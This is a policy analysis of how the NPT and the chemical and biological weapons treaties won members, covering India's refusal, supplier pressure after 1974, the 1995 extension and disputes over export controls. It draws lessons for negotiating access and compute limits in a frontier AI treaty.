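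Article V of the treaty promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. Mexico's chief delegate at the General Assembly, Alfonso García Robles, considered a late improvement to the article perhaps the most important of the amendments, and he expected the benefits to become enormous very soon. But the article has been virtually a dead letter, as Burr puts it, because Washington came to treat the explosive devices as weapons that carried the same dangers to public health. Mexico had put much of its effort into securing a technology that proved nearly worthless. Governments bargaining over AI access could misjudge just as badly which kind of access will matter in ten years.

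Mexico's draft of Article VI called on the nuclear powers to negotiate with "all speed" towards a test ban, an end to weapons manufacture and the elimination of stockpiles. Even this draft obliged them only to negotiate, but American diplomats objected to "all speed" because other members might use it at a review conference to accuse them of failure. Roshchin, the Soviet co-chair, was less worried because he expected the two sides to be negotiating in Geneva for years anyway. The co-chairs cut the phrase and the list of goals. In February 1968 Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, complained that the obligation was now considerably weaker, and persuaded them to add "at an early date" and to specify nuclear disarmament. The State Department accepted her changes mainly to win non-aligned votes.

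The Latin American countries made six further suggestions in May 1968. García Robles (1968) wrote in *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* that the sponsors accepted two almost word for word and three in part. He told his government that the improvements had added at least 20 votes to the number the sponsors had first expected. He was describing his own success, but even on his figures the amendments broadened support without deciding the outcome. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and 75 votes would still have been enough to endorse it.

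Mexico also had little leverage. García Robles had told both superpowers on arriving in New York that Mexico would vote for the treaty even if they changed nothing. He also warned in his report that many of the 95 votes were not promises to join. Sweden, Libya, Thailand, Pakistan, Indonesia and Chile all said so when they voted. He advised Mexico not to sign that year unless the Soviet Union backed Latin America's nuclear-free zone. Mexico missed the signing ceremony on 1 July but later joined.

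### Why India refused

India abstained in the General Assembly vote on the treaty and has never joined it. Its diplomats said in public that the treaty let existing arsenals grow, had no firm link to disarmament, could hamper civil nuclear work and imposed inspections only on countries without nuclear weapons. India's delegate in Geneva, M. A. Husain, condemned the offer of nuclear explosion services as "atomic apartheid".

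*NPT@50*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, compares these arguments with three internal government papers of April 1968. The earliest, by Husain, treats the refusal as already decided. A committee of senior officials then told India's delegates to vote for stronger disarmament clauses but to say that these did not go far enough to let India sign. The delegates were not to propose amendments of their own, in case this implied that India would sign if they were adopted.

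Disarmament was one of India's reasons for refusing the treaty, but by April 1968 a better offer on it would not have changed India's answer, because officials had already decided to call any improvement inadequate. Husain doubted that nuclear disarmament belonged in a treaty about the spread of weapons, though he advised repeating the argument to justify the refusal.

Access to peaceful technology seems to have mattered least. In private Husain called the distinction between peaceful and military explosives "scientifically untenable", so the right India defended in public was also a right to develop a bomb. India was also willing to risk its civil nuclear supplies. In December 1967 Canada's high commissioner warned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that refusing the treaty could lead the Canadian parliament to review economic aid and nuclear cooperation. She replied that with China behind her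 and Pakistan "lurking on the sidelines" she had to keep the weapons option open.

This fits the view that security mattered most, since China had tested a bomb in 1964 and was free to build more. But the papers suggest that by 1968 India wanted to keep the option of building a bomb more than it wanted protection. Husain advised against stressing the Chinese threat, partly because the nuclear powers might respond by offering better security guarantees, which a government seeking protection would have welcomed.

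The papers do not rule out that India could have been persuaded earlier. In April 1967 the prime minister's secretary, L. K. Jha, toured major capitals seeking security guarantees, but the treaty's sponsors had little to offer. According to ACDA, the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told his Soviet counterpart that he did not care to have a nuclear war with Moscow just to get India's signature. The eventual Security Council resolution added nothing to existing duties under the UN Charter. A firm guarantee in 1966 or 1967 might have changed India's calculation, but only if it was credible against China.

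India's complaint about discrimination was at least partly sincere. The treaty's cut-off date of January 1967 gave China the legal status of a nuclear power and permanently denied it to India. Vikram Sarabhai, who ran India's atomic energy commission and opposed building a nuclear explosive, also wanted the superpowers to freeze their arsenals and accept equal rules on peaceful explosions. Fairer terms might have mattered to officials like him, but Gandhi and her closest advisers wanted to keep the freedom to build a nuclear explosive, and no amount of reactor fuel could make up for losing it.

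Refusals also spread within regions. Pakistan would not sign unless India did, and Rusk expected Brazil's delay to hold back Argentina and Chile. None of the three South American countries joined until the 1990s.

### Italy, Japan and South Korea after the Indian test

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it peaceful. The test at first discouraged states that were still hesitating over the treaty, but South Korea and Italy ratified in the spring of 1975 and Japan in June 1976. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, argues that the test led the United States and Canada to threaten to withhold nuclear supplies from hesitating states, and that the threats persuaded them to ratify.

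O'Mahoney uses declassified cables and minutes, mostly American, together with earlier histories. For each country, O'Mahoney examines whether the Indian test affected the local debate, whether suppliers changed their policy because of it, what the suppliers then did, and whether their actions influenced the decision to ratify. The main alternative explanation is that all three countries would have ratified when they did without pressure.

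American policy changed after India's nuclear test in May 1974. In 1969 President Richard Nixon had ordered officials not to press other countries to ratify. In January 1972 he told Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, that Japan might take its time, to keep any potential enemy worried, by which he meant China. Five days after India's test, his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, ordered a review of the policy. By August officials had identified Italy and Japan as countries that a threat to supplies might persuade to ratify.

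An agreement on inspections in 1973 had cleared the way for Italy to ratify the treaty, but India's nuclear test set off weeks of argument in the press and encouraged opponents in the foreign ministry. American officials hinted that fuel supplies and loans for new power stations would be safer if Italy joined. When Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome in March 1975, the Canadians said outright that they would consider Italy's request for uranium only after it ratified. Italian officials sought a waiver that would let Italy secure fuel without joining, but their partners refused. Prime Minister Aldo Moro later explained that Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries" on ratification.

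Japanese opponents of the treaty had two strong arguments. They had heard that Nixon did not want Japan to ratify, and in 1974 the United States announced plans to sell reactors to Egypt and Israel, which were both outside the treaty, so membership hardly seemed necessary to get reactors. Over the next two years, the United States tried to undo this impression. It tightened the terms of the Egyptian and Israeli deals, assured Tokyo that it wanted Japan to ratify, and said that membership would make nuclear exports easier. Early meetings of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group added to Japanese industry's alarm. A government representative told parliament that staying out would harm Japan's nuclear power industry.

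O'Mahoney finds that Canada acted before the United States to get South Korea to ratify the treaty. In December 1974 the Canadian cabinet made ratification a condition of selling South Korea a reactor, and the foreign minister put this in writing on 6 January 1975. Until that January, South Korean diplomats at the IAEA had met any mention of the treaty with "little more than blank stare", as the American ambassador reported. South Korean ministers recommended acceptance on 23 January, and on 26 February a Canadian diplomat learned that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify. Most earlier scholars credited American pressure, because a senator introduced a resolution to delay a reactor loan on 7 March and South Korea ratified in April. Park gave his formal approval on the same day as the resolution, but he seems to have made the decision by then.

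The evidence is strongest for South Korea, because the condition, the recommendation and the decision followed one another within weeks. Moro's explanation is also persuasive, although a prime minister may find it convenient to blame foreigners for an unpopular decision. Japan is the weakest case, because it was also settling its own inspection arrangements with the IAEA and two years passed between the test and ratification. All three countries eventually ratified, so they are little help in judging how often such threats fail. Canada's warning to India in 1967, for example, failed completely.

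In terms of the joining rule, the suppliers mostly lowered the value of staying out. They offered Italy and Japan little that was new and threatened to withhold what both already had or expected. Such a threat works only on a state that already depends on the supplier. Chip suppliers could use it against a country with large data centres to fill, but would have much less leverage over one that had never received any chips.

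The threat also got South Korea to ratify the treaty more easily than to comply with it. South Korea continued its secret weapons programme until December 1976, more than a year and a half after ratifying. It gave up only after the United States had made further threats and the programme had made little technical progress.

### Fair exchange, fear or pressure

The record does not fit well with the best-known explanation of the NPT's wide membership, a "grand bargain" in which non-nuclear states gave up weapons in return for civil technology and a promise of disarmament. If this bargain fully explained membership, members should have received more nuclear help than non-members, and countries that relied on nuclear power should have joined early. But one statistical study that O'Mahoney discusses found that, on average, membership either made no difference to civil nuclear assistance or was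 associated with fewer cooperation agreements. Italy and Japan badly wanted nuclear power, yet they joined late.

O'Mahoney answers the statistics by arguing that states threatened with a cutoff joined before it happened, so the data do not record the punishment they avoided. This is a good reply to the claim that technology was irrelevant, but it gives less support to the idea of a fair exchange, because it implies that several important members joined to avoid a loss. The evidence for the disarmament half of the bargain is stronger. Miki Takeo, Japan's foreign minister, told the Americans in 1967 that without a disarmament commitment it would be hard to convince non-nuclear countries to join, and the sponsors accepted Article VI to win votes.

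Each state is safer if its neighbours have no bomb. If this concern drove decisions about the treaty, states would join if their rivals joined and stay out if a rival stayed out, and countries under an ally's protection would find joining easier. Pakistan's position fits this pattern almost perfectly. Chile said its signature would depend on enough other states joining, and Italy worried that its neighbours might stay out. West Germany wanted to be sure the treaty would not outlast the American nuclear guarantee. But fear of neighbours cannot explain when Italy and South Korea joined, because suppliers set the deadline.

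The third view is that the two superpowers pressed other states to join because they wanted to keep their nuclear monopoly. It predicts that states will join when the superpowers press them and delay when they do not. The superpowers' joint drafting of the treaty fits this view, and so does Japan's hesitation while Nixon was privately discouraging it from joining. However, the West German and Dutch parliaments approved the treaty before India's nuclear test, when official American policy was still not to apply pressure. In Italy and South Korea, the strongest pressure came from Canada, which had no weapons monopoly to protect.

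None of these explanations covers every member, and most members probably had simple reasons for joining. An American strategy paper of April 1968 proposed isolating the "near-nuclear" countries from the "overwhelming majority" with no prospect of building a bomb. That majority gave up little by joining and was plainly safer in a world with fewer nuclear states. Their signatures make up most of the treaty's large total, but they are weak evidence of what it takes to persuade a state that has a programme to give up. An ordinary country would sacrifice more by giving up advanced AI than it did by giving up the bomb, because it could lose an industry.

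### A treaty with an expiry date

The original American and Soviet drafts would have made the treaty permanent. Italy and Japan suggested letting members leave if the nuclear powers made no progress on disarmament within five years. Rusk and Foster told Italy's ambassador that Moscow would never agree. Italy then asked to limit the treaty to 15 or 20 years. The compromise was a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect, at which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. The sponsors also agreed to review conferences every five years if a majority requested them.

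The 25-year term was a hedge against broken promises. A state that doubted the nuclear powers could join knowing that they would one day need its vote to extend the treaty. This eased the commitment problem by giving the sponsors a reason to show some progress before the deadline. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, still objected to giving up the nuclear option for as long as 25 years when nobody could foresee conditions in the region. A weakness of the hedge was that non-nuclear members could punish the sponsors only by letting the treaty lapse, which would end the protection it gave them from one another.

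Many members were already dissatisfied before the vote on extending the treaty. At an early review conference, most participants thought the nuclear powers had not met their disarmament obligation, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*. When the extension conference opened in New York in April 1995, the Acronym Institute counted 78 states that supported indefinite extension in their opening statements. Of 38 others, seven Arab states opposed it unless every country joined the treaty, including Israel; three opposed it outright, ten proposed alternatives and 18 stated no preference.

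The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted a decision without a divisive vote. According to Selezneva (2025), Canada and South Africa mediated between the nuclear powers and the mostly non-aligned states that had originally opposed indefinite extension. Members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely as part of a package. In return, the nuclear powers accepted a stronger review process and a set of disarmament goals. These included a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, talks to end production of material for bombs, and systematic efforts to reduce arsenals. A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, the Arab states' main demand.

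Non-nuclear members permanently gave up their power over renewal in return for promises of future action by the sponsors. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but the US Senate refused to approve it, and the talks on bomb material stalled. George Bunn, who had helped negotiate the NPT for the United States, later wrote in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that Washington had won the extension with promises and had not complied with some of its obligations. At the 2000 review conference, the nuclear powers made a stronger promise, an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals (quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Abolition Scenarios*).

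By 2018 the treaty's sponsors, the United States and Russia, had cut their arsenals to 85% below Cold War levels, as Burr notes. But both were modernising the weapons they kept, and nobody had set a date for eliminating them. Because Article VI requires negotiation in good faith but sets no numerical targets, the nuclear states could see this record as compliance while the non-nuclear states saw it as betrayal.

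Some members decided to work around the nuclear powers. After three international conferences on the human consequences of nuclear war, Austria pledged to seek ways to prohibit the weapons. Mexico urged all states to consider a binding ban, according to a United Nations (2015) document from that year's review conference. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans every member from possessing nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations.

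Disappointment over disarmament and concern about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons were both causes of the new treaty banning them. Supporters of the ban did not abandon the NPT, from which only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. They had good reason to stay, because the NPT still restrained their neighbours. But the sponsors' broken or half-kept promises made many members unwilling to agree to anything further, and the 2026 review conference ended without agreement.

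## Export controls on states that had already joined: nuclear, chemical and biological treaties

States that had given up nuclear weapons under the NPT objected to slow disarmament. They also objected that suppliers could refuse to sell them civil nuclear technology, even though Article IV recognised their right to it. Members of the chemical and biological weapons treaties have the same complaint about refusals. In all three fields, exporting countries coordinate their refusals through supplier clubs, groups of states that agree on export controls outside the treaty. Most importing countries don't belong to these clubs and have nowhere to appeal a refusal.

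| Treaty | What members may expect | Supplier club | What led exporters to form it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (in force 1970) | Article IV: the fullest possible exchange of civil nuclear equipment, materials and information | Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 governments | India's nuclear test in 1974 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Article X: a similar exchange in biology | Australia Group, which extended its lists to biology in the early 1990s | Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran in the 1980s |
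| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Article XI: no trade restrictions incompatible with the treaty | Australia Group, 42 countries and the European Union | The same attacks |

To apply the joining rule, a state has to guess p, the probability that sponsors will keep their promise, before it signs. It finds out how accurate the guess was when it applies for an export licence.

### Nuclear supply and the exemption for India

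The NPT requires exporters to insist on inspections when they sell nuclear material or equipment to non-nuclear states. In the early 1970s a group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, began to work out which goods this covered. India's nuclear test in May 1974 convinced several governments that they needed to do more. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Seven exporters began to meet in London in 1975, including the Soviet Union and France, though France had not joined the treaty. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published their first guidelines in 1978. The group decides by consensus, but each government issues its own licences.

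A nuclear test by a state outside the treaty had prompted suppliers to form the club, but its rules also applied to treaty members. At the 1975 review conference, according to Reaching Critical Will, some members were already objecting that non-members got better terms, because they could import nuclear goods without opening all their peaceful sites to inspectors. In 1980 developing states criticised restrictive export policies, and some participants regretted that suppliers often accepted weaker inspections from non-members than from members. In 1990 non-aligned states were still protesting against what they saw as unjustified restrictions on developing members.

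In 1985 some members proposed an obvious remedy, which was for suppliers to sell only to countries that let inspectors into all their nuclear sites. The suppliers adopted this condition in 1992. NPT members endorsed it in 1995, in the package of decisions that made the treaty permanent.

In September 2008 the suppliers exempted India from the condition at the urging of the United States. India had never joined the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. The exemption let it buy reactors and fuel for its civil sites while keeping its military sites closed to inspectors. In return, India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, accept some stricter inspection rules and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

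The exemption gave India most of the civil trade that Article IV offers to members, even though India had kept the bomb. Supporters fairly pointed out that inspectors would see more of India's nuclear industry than before, and that India had not broken a treaty it had never signed. In the joining rule, such an exemption raises N, the value of staying out, for any country large enough to expect the same treatment. Few countries are that large, so the exemption probably damaged the NPT's reputation more than its membership.

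### Iran's campaign in 1995

Iran attacked the supplier clubs at the 1995 NPT review and extension conference. It argued that Article IV entitled members to unrestricted and even preferential access to peaceful nuclear technology, according to the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995). Iran wanted to abolish the clubs and have all NPT members openly run any controls that were still necessary. Indonesia asked for universal and legally binding rules. A working paper from the non-aligned states proposed a committee to set export criteria and ensure supply to members.

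The exporters answered that nobody had promised this. The American delegation said Article IV was never meant as "an assistance or resource transfer provision" and that members could choose whom to help. Canada called each deal a sovereign decision. The wording supported these governments, because the treaty's sponsors had kept any duty to contribute out of Article IV in 1967.

Australia and Britain argued that export controls were a minor obstacle. They said nuclear power was spreading slowly because it was expensive and many countries lacked the engineers, infrastructure and finance for it. This is convincing for most developing countries, which could not have paid for a reactor even if every exporter had offered one.

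Few states backed Iran fully. Indonesia was content with the cooperation it had received. Malaysia had never experienced discrimination, although it wanted a forum where members could take complaints. By early May the committee on peaceful uses had nearly finished its text. Then Iran's delegate, on direct instructions from his government, insisted on restoring a paragraph against "unilaterally enforced restrictive measures". Days earlier, President Bill Clinton had criticised Iran's reactor deal with Russia and called for a trade embargo. The rest of the non-aligned group did not support Iran's demand.

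The strongest grievance therefore came from a state that suppliers distrusted and whose supplies they were trying to stop. Many other states shared only a milder wish for clear rules and a hearing. This wish should be much easier to satisfy, because an exporter can grant a hearing without selling anything.

### Chemical trade and the Australia Group

In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought much of the equipment and many of the ingredients from Western companies, often legally. Australia invited other exporting countries to a meeting in Brussels in 1985. This became the Australia Group, which has since kept common lists of chemicals and equipment that need an export licence. Its guidelines are not legally binding.

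The Australia Group existed before the Chemical Weapons Convention, so developing countries wanted to know during the negotiations whether its export controls would continue. In August 1992 Australia's ambassador told negotiators in Geneva that the group's members would review their controls, with the aim of removing them for states that complied fully with the new treaty. This helped win support for the text. The convention took effect in 1997, and the group still maintains its control lists.

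The exporters could do this because they had promised only to review the controls, and each could judge for itself which states were complying fully. Article XI gives them similar discretion, since an exporter can argue that any control aimed at preventing chemical weapons is compatible with the treaty. Iran, whose soldiers Iraq had attacked with chemical weapons, became one of the group's most persistent critics. India also criticised the group for years before joining it in 2018.

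The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members one clear trading advantage. Members may not supply the most dangerous listed chemicals to non-members, and since 2000 the ban has also covered a second list, which includes some chemicals with industrial uses. A country with a chemical industry therefore loses supplies by staying out, which lowers N. The convention now has 193 members, more than the NPT. Many of them have little or no chemical industry and must have joined for other reasons, but the trade ban at least ensured that outsiders did not get better terms than members, as they had in nuclear trade.

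### The suppliers' case

Exporters have strong reasons to keep control of their licences. Much of the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civil and military uses. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb. Thiodiglycol is used to make some inks and mustard gas, and a fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. An exporter has to guess the buyer's intentions, which may change after delivery, and it cannot take back what the buyer's engineers have learned.

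Joining a treaty is also weak evidence of good intentions. Iraq belonged to the NPT throughout the 1980s while it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and investigators from the convention's agency later concluded that Syrian forces had carried out chemical attacks after it joined. If exporters had dropped their controls for every treaty member, they would have dropped them for Iraq and Syria.

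According to the Acronym Institute, France said in 1995 that export controls obstructed only countries "beyond the pale", and named Iraq, Libya and North Korea. All three had or later developed secret nuclear weapons programmes. Libya's became public only in 2003, so exporters had been right to suspect it while it was apparently a member in good standing.

The treaties also impose duties on exporters. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention may not help anyone make biological weapons. A government that sold freely to satisfy Article X could therefore violate another article of the same treaty.

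But exporters have cheated too. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that sponsored the biological convention, went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Exporters also treat their friends more leniently than their rivals, as the exemption for India suggests, and an importer that is refused often cannot tell whether the reason is security, politics or commercial advantage. The suppliers' case is a good reason to have controls, but a weaker reason to keep the criteria and the refusals secret from importers.

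### Did civilian nuclear help spread the bomb?

Nuclear export controls are easier to justify if civil assistance makes weapons programmes more likely. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) tested this with more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. States that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially if they faced a security crisis after the help arrived. Fuhrmann found that even seemingly harmless assistance, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, had this effect. Fuhrmann suggests that civil help leaves a country with skilled people and equipment, so a bomb looks cheaper and more feasible when its leaders begin to want one.

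*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, a source of help that earlier research had left out. Much of the programme concerns medicine, farming and water. The study found that states receiving projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to engage in weapons programmes. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), in their introduction to the same journal issue, listed this among the strongly counterintuitive results, because the agency that inspects for weapons also seemed to make them more likely.

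A rough calculation shows how large such an effect could be. About 20 countries seriously pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, when the world had on average about 130 states. The chance that a given state would start a programme in a given year was therefore about 0.3%. Suppose, for illustration, that civil nuclear help doubled it to 0.6%. Over 20 years, the chance would rise from about 6% to about 11%. That increase would matter a great deal to neighbouring states, but because weapons programmes are rare, roughly nine out of ten recipients would still not try to build a bomb.

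Critics doubt that civil help caused the weapons programmes. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. In his own research, Kroenig attributes the danger mainly to sensitive assistance, such as weapon designs or plants that produce bomb material, rather than to ordinary civil cooperation. A leader who already wants a bomb may seek civil help as a first step or as cover, in which case civil help and weapons programmes would occur together even if the help did not lead anyone to want a bomb.

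Suppliers also have reasons for choosing particular customers. Fuhrmann's earlier dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, treats nuclear exports as a tool of foreign policy. For example, if suppliers favour partners who face a common enemy, those partners may want a bomb because of the enemy rather than the exports. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but probably cannot remove it, because a government's secret intentions are hard to measure.

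Hymans (2011) argues that civil cooperation may often hamper weapons work in developing countries, because it gives their scientists foreign contacts and chances to leave, and a badly run programme can lose its best people. His main case is Yugoslavia under Tito, so the argument may not apply to a state that manages its scientists well. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) gives a broader reason to doubt that civil programmes lead to weapons. It argues that a country with nuclear power stations attracts more scrutiny and has more to lose if foreign suppliers cut it off. The pressure on Italy and South Korea to ratify the NPT in 1975 worked because they depended on foreign suppliers.

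These findings conflict less than they seem to, because civil nuclear help can make a bomb easier to build while dependence on suppliers gives a state more to lose by trying. Together they support tight controls on enrichment and reprocessing, the two routes to bomb material, better than they support broad limits on nuclear training or power reactors. AI chips are harder to control selectively because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model.

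Aid through an international body can still stop for political reasons, or for what recipients see as political reasons. After the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, the IAEA's board cancelled or suspended some of the agency's projects there. Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela complained that the programme had become a political tool, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. Western diplomats replied that the board could not support projects that might lead to a bomb. A UN-run AI fund would face the same dispute if a recipient came under suspicion. Moving aid from sponsors to an international body would therefore reduce the commitment problem but not remove it.

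### The biological protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors or inspection agency. In 1995 its members began to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations and laboratory visits. Developing countries wanted something in return under Article X, which gives members a right to the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Non-aligned states asked for a committee on cooperation, and delegations clashed repeatedly over Article X, according to *BWC Article X* (2025). Some states wanted to limit members' refusals to export to one another. Exporters suspected that such rules would let buyers challenge the Australia Group's controls one licence at a time.

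By the spring of 2001 the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft protocol of about 200 pages. In July the United States rejected it and said that no amount of redrafting would help. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. They also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls. At the review conference that December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. Members could agree only to suspend the conference for a year, and they never resumed the protocol talks.

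The dispute over access made the draft harder to agree on but probably did not decide the outcome. The United States, the leading technology holder, refused the stricter treaty. Its main objections concerned inspections, and it would probably have raised them even if every developing country had dropped its demands under Article X. Developing countries lost the cooperation committee along with the inspections, and *BWC Article X* notes that without a protocol each member still decides for itself what the article requires.

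### The biological talks at the end of 2026

Members tried again in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, note that its mandate includes possible legally binding measures. The planned package would create one body to advise on science and another to organise cooperation under Article X. In August 2026 delegates reordered paragraphs so that the two bodies' terms would mirror each other. This suggests that they see one body as a condition for agreeing to the other.

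After the August session in Geneva, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the group works by consensus, and no delegation is committed to any paragraph unless members adopt the whole text. The group's last session will run from 7 to 11 December, and it must report to a review conference in 2027.

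Export refusals are still among the hardest subjects. Importing countries want to be able to challenge them, and exporters want to keep the sovereign right to decide. CBW Events describes sanctions and trade restrictions as probably the most challenging issue, and says views have hardly changed in decades. India and Norway led a small group that sought a compromise. In August delegates accepted a paragraph on transfer restrictions once it only recalled what earlier review conferences had said, but one of its two sub-paragraphs remained unresolved. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also found that transfer controls were deeply contested after the session.

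The commitment to fund cooperation has weakened during the negotiations. India reminded delegates that the proposed trust fund was originally to be financed by compulsory contributions, and that they had switched to voluntary ones to try to reach consensus. Delegates then disagreed about who could contribute. The United States objected to donors that are not members of the convention, which would rule out the European Union as a body. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not pay.

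Rich exporters and poor importers do not always take opposite sides in these disputes. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the direction of the talks. In August the United States alone opposed wider funding and rejected one compromise on how to choose scientific experts. It also questioned references to legally binding verification. A few individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. It bans the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of Article X. Exporters could then discuss investigations and science without offering cooperation in return, so developing countries would lose their main source of leverage.

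### Peaceful uses at the 2026 nuclear review conference

The demand for civil nuclear technology has changed little since 1968. At a preparatory meeting in 2024, the non-aligned members asked for the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, according to the United Nations record, which is almost word for word what Article IV already contains. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), which eleven mostly Western countries submitted to the same meeting, covers export controls and cooperation together. Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still lists peaceful uses among the subjects that divide members.

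But the review conference held in New York in April and May 2026 failed for reasons other than this disagreement. On 22 May its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that members could not agree on a final document, making it the third review conference in a row to end without one. He said a major reason was a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Every non-nuclear member has already accepted that obligation. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran, while Iran refused to be named and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

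Analysts agree that the dispute over Iran was the immediate cause of the 11th NPT Review Conference's failure, but differ over what else contributed. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Kingston Reif, writing in *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), also treats Washington's insistence on singling out Iran as central to the failure. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds the nuclear powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five nuclear-weapon states working together to cut specific disarmament commitments from the draft, but report no comparable dispute over export licences or technical aid.

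The Iranian dispute is partly about peaceful uses, because Iran claims a right to enrich uranium under Article IV. But it differs from the ordinary complaint about access in two ways. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, so other members doubted that its programme was peaceful. Iran was also protesting against air attacks, which are far more serious than a refused licence. A country deciding whether to open its nuclear or computing sites to inspectors might reasonably ask whether inspection would protect those sites or help an enemy find them. It could sympathise with Iran on that question without sympathising with Iran's old campaign against the supplier clubs.

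### Withdrawal, cheating or refusal

Disappointment over access has not led members to leave these treaties. No state has withdrawn from the chemical or biological convention. North Korea, the only state to announce that it was leaving the NPT, did so in 2003 and blamed American hostility. It also had a grievance about access. The United States had promised in 1994 to arrange two power reactors in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme, and the reactors were years behind schedule. But North Korea had begun to seek uranium enrichment in secret, and the reactors were part of a separate deal to stop a suspected weapons programme. The case shows how a promise of access can break down when each side doubts the other, but it is poor evidence that ordinary export controls cause withdrawals.

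Export controls may have contributed to cheating in Iran's case. Iranian officials have said that they hid nuclear purchases and facilities because the United States kept blocking lawful purchases. Washington did press several countries to cancel nuclear deals with Iran in the 1980s and 1990s, which could explain why Iran concealed its suppliers. It does not explain the work on nuclear explosives that, according to the IAEA's assessment, Iran carried out before the end of 2003. Iraq and Libya bought what they could in secret because they wanted weapons, and better access to civil technology would more likely have helped them build weapons than persuaded them to stop trying.

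The most common response to these controls is to refuse further obligations. After discovering Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA developed stricter inspections, which members adopted in 1997 as the Additional Protocol. It gives inspectors more information and access to places a state has not declared. In the 1995 debates, several non-aligned speakers warned that stronger inspections must not hamper development, though Mexico warmly supported them. More than 140 states have since brought the protocol into force, so most developing countries with a grievance about access accepted it anyway.

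Brazil and Egypt are the best-known states that refused, and access is not the main reason for either. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil ruled out accepting new restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. It also wants to protect the design of its centrifuges. Egypt objects that Israel remains outside the NPT. Access may matter somewhat more than these explanations suggest, because a government with several grievances may publicly cite the most respectable one.

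The clearest resistance came when suppliers tried to narrow the original promise. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that they sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment only to states that already had working plants. Non-aligned members rejected this as a rewriting of Article IV, and some suppliers disliked it too. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group settled on a list of conditions, including the Additional Protocol or an alternative that Argentina and Brazil could meet through their joint inspection agency. As members of the group, both countries could block its decisions, while states outside it could only protest.

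Such refusals would do more harm to a frontier AI treaty than to the NPT. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes, so the NPT's basic rules have lasted for more than half a century. If better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given AI capability, the sponsors would have to lower the treaty's training limits repeatedly. Each change would give a dissatisfied member another chance to refuse, unless the members had delegated the decision to a technical body in advance. They would be less willing to delegate it if they already felt cheated over access.

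Before anyone signs, sponsors could reduce this risk by settling which export controls will end for members and who decides whether a member has complied. They could also give buyers who are refused a licence reasons and a hearing, much as Malaysia wanted in 1995. Exporters would resist disclosing reasons based on secret intelligence. A hearing would not satisfy a government in Iran's position, but it might satisfy many of the others, which have seldom been refused a licence and mainly want to know that they could object to a refusal.

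## Ozone and climate: the same promise of money and technology, kept and not kept

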